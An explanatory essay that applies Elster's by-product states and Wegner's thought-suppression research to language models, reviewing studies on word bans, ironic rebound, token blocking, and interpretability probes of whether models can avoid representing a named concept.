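# Instructing language models into states that can only be reached indirectly

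## States that cannot be reached by aiming at them

Some states tend to become harder to reach when someone tries to reach them on request. The standard example is the instruction "be spontaneous". Spontaneous actions are unprompted and unplanned, so a guest who starts dancing because the host demanded spontaneity has acted on a prompt, and probably on a hasty plan as well. Instructions not to think of something, to stop trying, or to forget a known fact raise related difficulties. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such instructions in people for decades. Users now give the same instructions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model will almost always respond, but its response may only look like the state the user wanted.

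Someone told to be spontaneous can still be partly spontaneous. An actor in an improvised comedy steps forward on cue without knowing what the next line will be. Because the actor is obeying a cue, the decision to speak isn't spontaneous, but the words can be. Whether the instruction can work therefore depends largely on which part of the behaviour has to be spontaneous and which part the attempt spoils.

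### Elster's by-product states

The best-known account of such states comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who published it in a 1981 article, *States that are essentially by-products*, and reworked it into a chapter of the same title in his book *Sour Grapes*. In the chapter, Elster (1983) defines a by-product state as one that can come about only as a side effect of actions taken for other ends. He gives spontaneity as an example. A man who cycles to work to save money also gets fit, but his fitness is not a by-product state in Elster's sense, because he could have aimed at it.

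Elster names two mistakes that people make about these states. The moral fallacy of by-products is trying to bring about a desirable one directly, which he considers certain to fail. The intellectual fallacy is noticing the state in somebody and explaining it as the result of an effort to reach it, when its presence is a sign that nobody made that effort. In the 1981 article, he makes fun of the diarist who hopes that posterity will remember him for his unrivalled sincerity, which Elster compares to wanting fame as an anonymous donor. He adds that words like "sincerity" and "dignity" sound faintly ridiculous when people apply them to themselves.

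Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, lists more everyday cases: forgetting, believing, falling asleep, laughing, and overcoming a stutter. Trying for them usually achieves nothing and can make matters worse. The attempts do not all fail for the same reason. With a stutter, the speaker's attention to their speech interferes with it, and Elster makes a similar point about the musician who plays for glory. In other cases, the motive itself disqualifies the result. Elster retells Montaigne's story of Aristodemus, whom the Spartans judged the most courageous man in a battle but refused the prize because he had fought to wipe out an earlier disgrace.

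In the 1981 wording, nobody can bring about a by-product state both intelligently and intentionally, but someone could still do so intentionally but not intelligently. In a 2007 footnote, Elster describes a child who orders someone to laugh, and the person laughs out loud because the order is so preposterous. The child intended the laughter but got it by luck, since the person was not obeying.

Nobody can fall asleep just by deciding to, but anyone can decide to take a sleeping pill, and the pill works whatever the reason for taking it. In *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster treats technologies of this kind as an important objection and devotes a separate part of the chapter to them. In 2007 he writes that by-product states do not come about "by a simple decision". Sleep fits this description, even though a pill can bring it about indirectly. He also writes that people cannot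 realise such states by actions "motivated only by the desire to realize them". Sleep does not fit this second description, because taking a pill in order to sleep is an action of that kind.

The blog post *essential byproducts* (2006) draws the line more clearly. Some goals only require an indirect strategy, which a person can adopt for the sake of the goal. Others require the person to act for reasons that are independent of the goal. The post's example is happiness, supposing that the good life includes genuine friendship and that genuine friends value each other for their own sake. An indirect strategy doesn't work for an egoist who makes friends in order to be happy, because the ulterior motive remains.

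Spontaneity, like sleep, seems to be a state that people cannot reach by aiming at it. Someone who wants more spontaneous evenings can deliberately go out with friends who never book anything, and the rest of the night can still be unplanned. This route is indirect in the sense that matters for language models, because the person arranges conditions under which the state tends to arise instead of asking for the state.

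### Commands to other people

In most of these examples, someone wants to bring about the state in themselves. Instructing a model is more like commanding somebody else, which Elster discusses separately and also considers self-defeating.

Psychotherapists had worked on it before him. In 1956 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues described the "double bind", in which a person in authority, often a parent, repeatedly makes conflicting demands, and the subject cannot satisfy them all, point out the conflict, or leave. Later research did not support the group's hypothesis that double binds are part of the cause of schizophrenia, but their description of the demands has held up better.

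*Menschliche Kommunikation*, the German edition of Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson's *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), distinguishes contradictory demands from paradoxical ones. A child whose father says "stay" and whose mother says "come here" faces a contradiction, but can still obey one parent and put up with the other's anger. A child told to "be spontaneous" has no such choice, because complying isn't spontaneous and not complying is disobedience. An adult guest given the same demand can easily escape it by telling the host it is silly, which is why the speaker's authority matters so much in the original account.

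The same book also covers "symptom prescription", a treatment that uses the paradox. The therapist tells a patient to produce the symptom on purpose. The patient has experienced the symptom as spontaneous, and a symptom performed on request is no longer spontaneous. The literal content of the therapist's instruction is therefore different from the result the therapist wants.

### Trying not to think of a white bear

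Elster mentions an old commonplace among moralists, that nothing fixes an experience in memory so firmly as trying to forget it. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider, Carter and White, 1987) reports an experiment on a similar idea. Students said aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell each time they thought of it. They failed more than once a minute on average. When the experimenters then told them to think of the bear, they reported it more often than students told to think of it from the beginning. This effect is called ironic rebound, in which trying to suppress a thought leaves it more accessible than it would otherwise have been. In a second experiment, the rebound was smaller among students who were given a red Volkswagen to think of whenever the bear came to mind.

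Wegner's explanation, which he set out fully in 1994, is that suppressing a thought involves two processes. The first is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about. The second is a mostly unconscious monitor that takes little effort and checks whether the unwanted thought has come back. This checking keeps the thought slightly active. The search keeps the thought out of mind as long as the person puts enough effort into it. When the person is tired or busy, the search weakens but the monitor continues, and the thought returns. When the person stops suppressing the thought, the search stops too, and the thought remains unusually easy to bring to mind.

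The explanation predicts that a thought will become more frequent both during suppression and afterwards, but the evidence for the two effects differs. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* and found a rebound after suppression whether or not participants had a second task. The thought became more frequent during suppression only when they had one. So the popular claim that telling people not to think of something makes them think of it more is true after suppression, but during suppression it is true only of distracted people. An undistracted person can suppress a thought moderately well for a while.

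Wegner's difficulty, unlike Elster's, is a weakness that comes in degrees, and a mind with more effort to spare or a better distraction would show less of it. Elster's objection to commanded spontaneity does not depend on how capable the person is. If an act has to be unprompted to count as spontaneous, no amount of skill makes a prompted act count. The difference matters when instructing language models because better training may remove the first kind of difficulty but cannot remove the second.

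### What an instruction does to a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The picking is called sampling. The model computes a score z for each token i, and the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is

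P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low T concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it out.

An instruction enters this process as more text, which changes the scores and therefore the probabilities of everything that follows. It does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and it is not passed to a separate mechanism for obeying instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked to name an animal gives "dog" a probability of 0.40 and "axolotl" a probability of 0.001. Adding "be spontaneous" before the request might lower "dog" to 0.05 and raise "axolotl" to 0.50. The likely answer is now more unusual, but it is also easier to predict, because the top choice has a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.40.

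A model learns to treat "Be spontaneous" as a request through further training. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, might follow the sentence with another line of dating advice, since it often appears in that context. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of requests with suitable responses, and usually also reward it for responses that people or other models rate highly. The resulting model follows requests and has habits about how to follow a given one.

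Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is text they generate for their own use before answering. The model samples the trace in the same way as the answer, and the answer depends on it. The trace can contain a plan, including a plan to make the answer seem unplanned. It doesn't record all the computation behind the answer, and a concept can influence that computation without appearing in anything the model writes. Each token produces a pattern of numerical activity inside the model, and the part of the pattern that carries a concept is the model's internal representation of that concept. Researchers look for these representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a given concept in the activity.

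### Output, process and internal state

A user who gives a model an instruction may want text with certain properties, may care how the model produces the text, or may want the model to be in a certain internal state while it works, whatever it writes. Ordinary language rarely distinguishes these.

A language model can follow the instruction "be spontaneous" more easily in its output than in its process. It might write that it has just decided to learn the accordion, and a reader who hadn't seen the prompt might well call the passage spontaneous. But the accordion appeared because the instruction made the model more likely to write the sort of thing people write when they want to seem spontaneous, and a model with a reasoning trace may have compared the accordion with a midnight swim first. Sampling at a temperature above zero does add real chance, but the program draws at random in the same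 way when the user asks for a sober summary of a tax form, and the instruction only changes the probabilities it draws from. There is no agreed measure of an internal state of spontaneity, so neither the accordion nor the model's own statement that it feels spontaneous can count as evidence of one.

Users can also commit Elster's intellectual fallacy when they ask a model for spontaneity. A user who receives a startling answer will naturally credit the instruction, although the same model might have given an equally startling answer without it. To find out whether the instruction made a difference, the user has to compare the answer with many responses to the same request without the instruction.

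The user has options that the model lacks. A model cannot remove a word from its prompt, but whoever writes the prompt can leave the word out or start a fresh conversation without it. Someone who wants variety can raise the temperature, or have an ordinary program pick a topic at random and pass it to the model. Developers can also train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In all these cases a person takes the indirect route for the model. A model with access to tools can sometimes take such a route itself, for instance by running a random-number program when a user asks for a random choice.

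The human theories suggest hypotheses about models, but these have to be tested by experiments on models. Elster's argument is about agents who act for reasons, and it is disputable whether a model has anything like the motive that spoils the egoist's friendships. Wegner's theory is about a mind with a limited capacity for effort. A model may have nothing like the search and monitor he describes and still have trouble with a suppression instruction, which names a word in order to exclude it. Naming the word puts it in the prompt, and words in a prompt tend to become more likely in the text that follows. A rebound in a model could therefore look like the human one but have a different cause. Wegner's account suggests checking the resemblance by giving the model a demanding second task while the suppression instruction is in force, to see whether the forbidden word becomes harder to keep out,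 as a forbidden thought does for people under mental load.

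## Told not to use a word

A language model asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" often answers "Paris". A person might instead say "the city on the Seine" or point out that the rule leaves no good answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) starts from this example and investigates when such bans fail and what happens inside a model when they do.

An instruction not to use a word restricts only the text, and anyone can check the result by searching for the word. It therefore doesn't defeat itself the way "be spontaneous" does. It is still difficult to obey because it has to name the word, which is often the one the model would otherwise have used.

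Rana tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test set has 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer. Some are idioms with the last word missing ("Spill the ___"), and others are facts, everyday knowledge, short descriptions or deliberately surreal sentences. Rana accepted a prompt only if a second model, which did not see the intended answer, gave the same word. Qwen received each prompt in two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and one also forbade the obvious word.

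To measure how strongly the model leans towards a word, Rana uses the probability that the answer begins with that word when there is no ban. The study calls this the semantic pressure, P₀:

P₀ = Σ_v P(v | prompt) · P(the word ends | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and the second factor excludes "Parisian". P₁ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt, so P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowers it. Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those containing the forbidden word.

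| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

Rana fitted a curve to these answers in which the chance of a violation is 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀)). This chance rises from 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when P₀ is 1. The curve predicts the averages well but single prompts poorly.

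Even in the last row, the ban worked more often than it failed, although without it the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time. The one-word format also makes the task harder than the opening example, because "the city on the Seine" is too long. To obey both rules, the model has to give a wrong or odd answer, unless it comes up with "Lutetia", the Roman name for Paris. The 44% failure rate therefore applies to a ban on the only good answer, whereas most bans in ordinary use allow other good answers.

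### Where the ban fails inside the model

Rana then counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes and only 0.19 in the failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt can hardly count as a failure unless the word is still likely under the ban. But the definition doesn't explain why the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 low-pressure failures, where the model probably wouldn't have used the word if nobody had mentioned it.

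The ban backfired, making the word more likely, in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In the remaining third, it changed the probability very little.

Greater attention to "Paris" than to "Do not" can't be what makes a ban fail. Attention is the mechanism in models of this kind that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one, and Rana measured how much of it went to each part of the instruction. The forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the study, from January 2026, had not compared failures with successes in this way. Rana later found this and several other errors and reran all the experiments.

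Successes and failures diverge late in the computation. Each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, takes the numerical activity from the layer below and adds to it through attention and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Up to about layer 21, the forbidden word is barely a candidate answer in either group. In the last six layers its score climbs, and under the ban it then falls again in successes but not in failures. At the final layer, for high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The ban thus counts against the word in both groups, but in failures a larger push towards the word outweighs it.

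Rana checked the location with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity in one run with activity recorded in another. As the model processed the prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its activity at one layer, at the position just before the answer, with activity from the run without the ban. Swaps at layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. Swaps at later layers undid the ban in successes, raising the word's probability by up to 0.38, but lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures.

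The largest of these effects is less informative than it looks, because the activity after the last layer determines the output. Replacing that activity brings back the answer the model gives without a ban. The finding that the swaps have no effect until around layer 18 is more useful. The drop in failures is also not typical, because Rana chose the 250 prompts for this test evenly across the pressure levels where possible. This gave the low-pressure failures, where the ban backfires, a larger share than they have in the full set.

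### Does the ban itself cause a rebound?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, go further than Rana and claim that language models show ironic rebound much as people do. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each gives a topic, such as farm animals, then an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and then up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text either relates to the topic, restates what came before, or is grammatical filler with little content. The researchers tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word, without having the models write anything.

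They express this probability as surprisal, −log₂ p, which is measured in bits and is high for unlikely words. Their measure of rebound is the change in surprisal

Δs(ℓ) = s_base − s(ℓ) = log₂ p(forbidden word | ℓ) − μ_base

Here ℓ is the load, the rank of the distracting text by length on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline μ_base is the average of log₂ p over the longest 5% of distractions, and s_base is the corresponding surprisal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sheep" has a probability of 0.004 straight after the instruction and 0.001 after a long distraction. The word is then four times as likely at the start, a change of 2 bits. Mann and colleagues count any positive change as rebound.

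The researchers found clearly positive values in eight of the nine models. The ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, showed almost no rebound, and a negative value after repetition. They suspect the cause is its training data, which they think contained more synthetic text, or its architecture. On average, the values were largest with related text, smaller with filler and smallest with repetition, but the models differed a good deal. When the researchers added up the rebound over all lengths, related text was highest in only five models, and in Bloom-560M repetition was slightly higher than related text.

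The measure doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because both sides of the comparison contain it and differ only in how long ago the model read it. The recent mention alone could produce a positive value, and a prompt that began "My uncle keeps sheep" might well show the same decline as more text followed. Some of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, are base models, which aren't trained to treat the ban as an instruction.

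The way the effect fades also fits this simpler explanation. In every combination of model and distraction except GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. Mann and colleagues write that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, which is hard to reconcile with this early decline. The choice of baseline also forces the average value close to zero at the longest lengths. In Wegner's theory, mental load lets the unwanted thought return, but here the forbidden word is most likely when the load is lowest.

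ReboundBench also has a matched condition without the negation. The researchers use it to define a suppression score, the average of log p(X | no ban) − log p(X | ban) over prompts with the same length of distraction, where X is the forbidden word. A negative score would mean that the ban made the word more likely, but they report no values. The matched condition also drops the whole instruction, so the word is never named in it. Even a strongly negative score would therefore mean only that naming and forbidding a word together make it more likely than doing neither.

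A better control would name the same word in the same place without forbidding it, as in "Feel free to mention sheep". If "sheep" were more likely after the ban than after this permission, the prohibition itself would be backfiring. If it were less likely, the prohibition would be working, though perhaps not enough to offset the effect of naming the word. Rana's baseline also doesn't name the word, so it can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of the mention. It does show that for most of Rana's prompts, a user is better off with the ban than without it.

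The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible, but only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They disabled its more than 1,000 attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism, one at a time to see how the probability of the forbidden word changed. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and some neighbouring heads had the opposite effect. This does not fit very well with Rana's result, which points to late layers. The two studies used different models and interventions, so each could be right about its own case, but nobody has yet shown a common mechanism for failed bans. Both studies also measure the word only as a possible output, so they don't show whether the concept stays active inside a model that successfully leaves the word out.

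### What obeying costs

A model that obeys a ban may give a worse answer because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions that call for long answers, such as explanations or practical advice. They added a small ban to each question, for instance on commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time. Another model compared each answer with one written without the ban and rated how thoroughly both covered the topic.

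The ratings fell by between 14% and 48%, depending on the model and the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, Mistral-7B lost 17%, Llama-3.1-8B 26%, GPT-4o-mini 31% and Qwen-2.5-7B 48%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B still lost 35%. In one example, banning commas reduced Llama-3.1-8B's response from a structured answer of 685 tokens to 297 tokens of plain prose.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so the researchers also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of the unrestricted answers and look for each one in the restricted answers. About half were missing. When bullet points were banned, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answer was which, found losses similar in size to those the judging models found.

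These losses are easy to miss. Quality seemed to drop by only 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, but by 23.4% when it compared the two answers side by side. An answer that omits half the material can still be accurate and well written, so a judge who hasn't seen the fuller version has no reason to mark it down. A direct comparison may exaggerate differences, but the missing claims suggest that the larger figure is closer to the truth here.

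The researchers attribute the loss to instruction tuning because base models showed no consistent loss under the same bans. On average, the base version of Qwen gained 7%, while the base versions of Llama and Mistral lost 8% and 11%. The difference between the base and tuned models is very large for Qwen but only 6 percentage points for Mistral, which is weak support for a general claim. The averages also combine large effects in both directions, such as a 23% loss when the Llama base model had to avoid "the" and a 17% gain when it had to avoid commas and bullet points together. Base models are also less likely to follow an added instruction, and a model that ignores a ban loses nothing from it.

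They propose that tuning teaches a model a few templates for a good long answer, and that banning something a template needs makes the model fall back on a short answer. The best evidence is that banning opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" shrank Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113, even though the ban restricts only the first few words. The researchers also trained probes to predict the length of an answer from the model's activity before it had written anything, and these predicted best in the models whose answers shrank most. This is weaker evidence, because when a ban drastically shortens a model's answers, a probe can predict length quite well just by detecting that the prompt contains a ban.

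### Asking for something else

The simplest indirect method is to leave the forbidden word out of the prompt and describe what is wanted. Rana suggests asking for general geographic terms instead of banning "Paris". This should help when mentioning the word causes the failure, but not when the model would have used the word anyway. Rana has not tested it. Users also can't always avoid mentioning the word, for instance when they want any number except 42.

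The evidence from neighbouring tasks is mixed. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models writing programs obeyed more than 99% of the rules that agreed with their coding habits, and did 9.3 percentage points worse on rules that went against them. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", and proposes spelling out the steps for the alternative, but it doesn't test this either.

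Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of the same rule in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their main test measured answer length, so it bears on word bans only indirectly. Across nine of the models, "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other lengths produced the right length 54.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". But a positive sentence with the number at the end reached only 36.7%, and in a run with eleven models, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" worked as well as the plain request. Rewriting a ban as a positive request may therefore help partly because the result is shorter and states the requirement sooner.

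Naming an alternative alongside the ban does not guarantee success either. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told models to avoid one subject and talk about a related one, such as British universities instead of American ones. In conversations designed to lead towards the forbidden subject, the small model OpenHermes-7B mentioned it in 33% of replies without the instruction and 36% with it.

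### Writing first and removing the word afterwards

Another approach is to impose the ban after the model has answered. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three models answer freely, then told them to rewrite the answer without commas, or without "the". When the ban applied from the start, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were 49% as long as its unrestricted ones, Mistral's 52% and Qwen's 13%. With the rewriting step, the figures were 96%, 91% and 59%. The models could evidently write long answers within the rule, although Qwen still did poorly without commas.

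The test used only ten questions and two bans, and it measured length instead of content. The request to rewrite also told the models to keep the answer comprehensive, which the ordinary ban did not, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction. The method is still appealing for word bans because a draft gives the model something to correct.

### Blocking the word

The program that picks each token can also make a word impossible. Before every choice, it sets the scores of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. Like Elster's sleeping pill, this works without any effort to comply. But many words consist of several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" would also block every other word that starts with that token.

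"Antislop" describes a method for removing overused words and phrases, such as the name "Elara", which Gemma-3-12B used in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Blocking the first tokens of 8,000 such patterns lowered the quality of the writing, as scored by GPT-5, from 68 to 28 out of 100. The paper's method instead waits until a whole forbidden pattern has appeared, returns to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and has the model choose again. The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At intermediate values a word can still appear when nothing else fits, so an essay on tapestries can mention tapestries. At full strength the method removed every pattern without lowering the quality score. It also reduced generation speed by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns, though a single forbidden word would slow generation far less.

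The party game Taboo can be used to compare telling a model to avoid words with blocking those words. A player describes a word without using five related ones, and the others guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 cards from the Italian edition to two open models. Without any ban, 34% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions avoided the forbidden words and their relatives. Telling the model to avoid them raised this to 91%, and blocking them raised it to 96–98%, depending on the method. Nearly all the remaining failures under blocking included the answer itself, which wasn't on the blocked list.

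Descriptions written with the word blocked were also better clues. Human guessers found the word from 38% of them, against 23% of those written under instruction alone, though with eight guessers and 80 cards the difference is only suggestive. Candussio and colleagues think that instruction makes a model cautious and vague, while blocking pushes it towards a precise paraphrase. Crude blocking also caused problems in this study. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens because "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian.

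They also tried changing Gemma's internal activity directly. For each forbidden word, they found the internal feature most active when the model read it, then pushed the model's activity away from those features as it wrote, without putting the words in the prompt. Only 56% of the descriptions kept to the rules, which is better than with no ban but much worse than when the model was told not to use the words.

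The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, obeyed the instruction in 97% of cases when it could write a reasoning trace first and in 72% when it could not. A trace could plausibly help by letting the model try out a description and discard it. But the comparison is flawed because the researchers applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, only in the reasoning condition. If a trace discussed the forbidden words, the penalty would make them less likely to appear in the description. The human players show a similar gap. They kept strictly to the rules in 82% of the descriptions they improvised aloud and in 97.5% of those they wrote with time to think.

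### Training a model to obey

Developers can also change the model itself. Paech and colleagues turned their corrections into training examples, each marking the first token of an overused phrase as wrong and several alternatives as right. After this training, Gemma-3-12B used 83% to 92% fewer of the listed patterns, at full speed and with almost no change in its quality score. Llama-3.3-70B used 66% fewer. GPT-5 scored the writing against a rubric, and this kind of scoring can miss lost content, as the work on commas showed. The list is also fixed before training, so the method suits a developer who wants to remove an overused name like "Elara" better than a user who wants to ban a word for one conversation.

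Castricato and colleagues trained models for that second situation. They generated 162,000 conversations in which a chatbot ended up mentioning a forbidden subject, had a model revise the last reply to remove the mention, and trained OpenHermes to prefer the revision. The trained 7B model mentioned the subject in 34% of replies when it was allowed and 17% when it was forbidden. Under the ban, the rate was 15% for the trained 13B model and 13% for GPT-4, which did not have this training. Because the test subjects differed from those in training, the models had learned to follow bans in general, which suggests that at least some of the earlier failures came from a lack of skill.

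If so, newer models should do better, but published failure rates for simple word bans on the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest figures are for texts that must avoid a particular letter, which is harder because models process tokens, not letters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorts the failures of fifteen models on this task. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 189 times and Claude Opus 4.7 failed 146 times. Failures in which the model attempted the task but slipped fell from 156 to 72. In 46 of its failures, Opus 4.7 used the forbidden letter while restating the rule.

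GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, and in 50 of those it used the banned letter while explaining that the task was infeasible. DeepSeek V4 Pro slipped 566 times. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show how often any of the models succeeded. A checker that only searches for the letter would count GPT-5.5's refusals and DeepSeek's slips as the same kind of failure.

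## Told not to think about something

To tell whether a model has obeyed an instruction not to think about aquariums, researchers look at its internal activity. Its written answer isn't enough, because if the task is to copy out a sentence about a painting, the copy looks the same whatever else was going on inside the model. Researchers count an internal representation of aquariums as the thought. This definition requires less than the everyday notion of thinking, and it leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

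A model has to process the word "aquariums" to follow the instruction, so it can't avoid representing the concept at that point in the prompt, and no training will change that. A person can't understand the request without briefly thinking of aquariums either. But the user presumably wants the model not to think about aquariums later, while it copies the sentence about the painting, which doesn't require thinking about them. Making this narrower request doesn't prevent the model from obeying it, so experiments are needed to find out how well models do.

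### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models at Anthropic, which develops them. Each prompt told the model to write a given sentence and nothing else, and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word while writing it.

To find out what aquariums look like in a model's activity, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums". Subtracting the average activity for 100 other words left a concept vector, a list of numbers that captures what is particular to aquariums. Lindsey then compared this vector, v, with the activity h at each token of the copied sentence, using their cosine similarity:

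cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The vectors of other words, unrelated to the prompt, served as a baseline.

When Claude Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, the concept showed up strongly about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, in spikes on particular tokens with no obvious pattern. When the model was told not to think about aquariums, the concept was weaker but still slightly above zero. The size of the effect varied a good deal between words and sentences, but on average all nine models represented the word more strongly under "think" than under "don't think". In most of them, the representation also stayed above the baseline under "don't think".

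Opus 4.1 gave very similar results when the instruction was replaced with an incentive, such as "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded". Lindsey also tried sentences that contain the same words but don't ask the model to think about anything, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent for these sentences, and also for a promise to reward the model if the user thought about aquariums. So the effect depends on more than whether "not" or "reward" appears near "aquariums".

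These controls explain the difference between "think" and "don't think" better than they explain the signal that remains above baseline under "don't think". The baseline words never appear in the prompt, so naming the concept may be enough to raise its signal above theirs.

### Why some of the concept remains

Lindsey thinks some attention heads probably attend to all earlier tokens to some extent, and so carry a trace of each word in the prompt to every later position. The model would then show some aquarium-related activity while copying the sentence, whatever the instruction was.

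The model represents a topic more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Lindsey suggests this is because the model marks some tokens as more worth attending to than others. Such a mechanism would be useful when a user asks the model to talk about a topic, and an instruction to think about a topic may trigger it too. Lindsey did not trace the circuit, so this explanation is a guess.

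The models differed in the last layer, whose activity determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the concept they had to think about was still above the baseline there, as if the model were partly preparing to say it. In Opus 4 and 4.1 it had fallen to the baseline. Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may just be more certain of the next token, especially when copying, and that the representation of that token then overwhelms everything else. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the newer models have learned to think about a concept without preparing to say it.

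These results also don't suggest that newer models are better at keeping a concept out. The fading involved a concept that the model was supposed to think about, and the difference between "think" and "don't think" was typically larger in the older, less capable models.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

A concept vector only finds a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method, the Jacobian lens, that turns the activity at any point into a ranked list of words. They first estimated how a small change in the activity at one layer changes the final layer's activity, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 samples of text:

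J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual conversion into token probabilities gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that such activity tends to make the model say that token at some point, though not necessarily next. A concept without a single-token name is hard to read this way.

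The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. Words such as "thinking" and "imagine" also appeared. In the final layers, the list switched to "edly", the next token in the sentence.

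In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in even later ones. A trace of the prompt carried forward by attention might produce "orange" by association with citrus fruits, but it could hardly produce "nine" and then "seven" unless the model was also doing the calculation. Instructions can therefore affect what a model computes alongside a task, even when the text it writes stays the same.

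To test the opposite instruction, Gurnee and colleagues compared "think about X" with "ignore X" and with no instruction. With no instruction, the target almost never came top of the list. Under "think about X" it did so in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. Under "ignore X" it did so much less often, but still sometimes. The researchers liken this to the white bear effect, because the instruction to ignore the concept brings it up when giving no instruction would not.

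The comparison with saying nothing has the same weakness here as in ReboundBench. But the researchers also varied the wording, and report that merely mentioning a concept can bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This is close to the control that ReboundBench lacked. If a mention brings up the concept nearly as much as "think about X", and "ignore X" brings it up far less, then "ignore X" seems to reduce the concept compared with a mere mention. "Don't think about X" reduced it less than "ignore X" did, so a user who can't avoid naming the concept may do better with "ignore".

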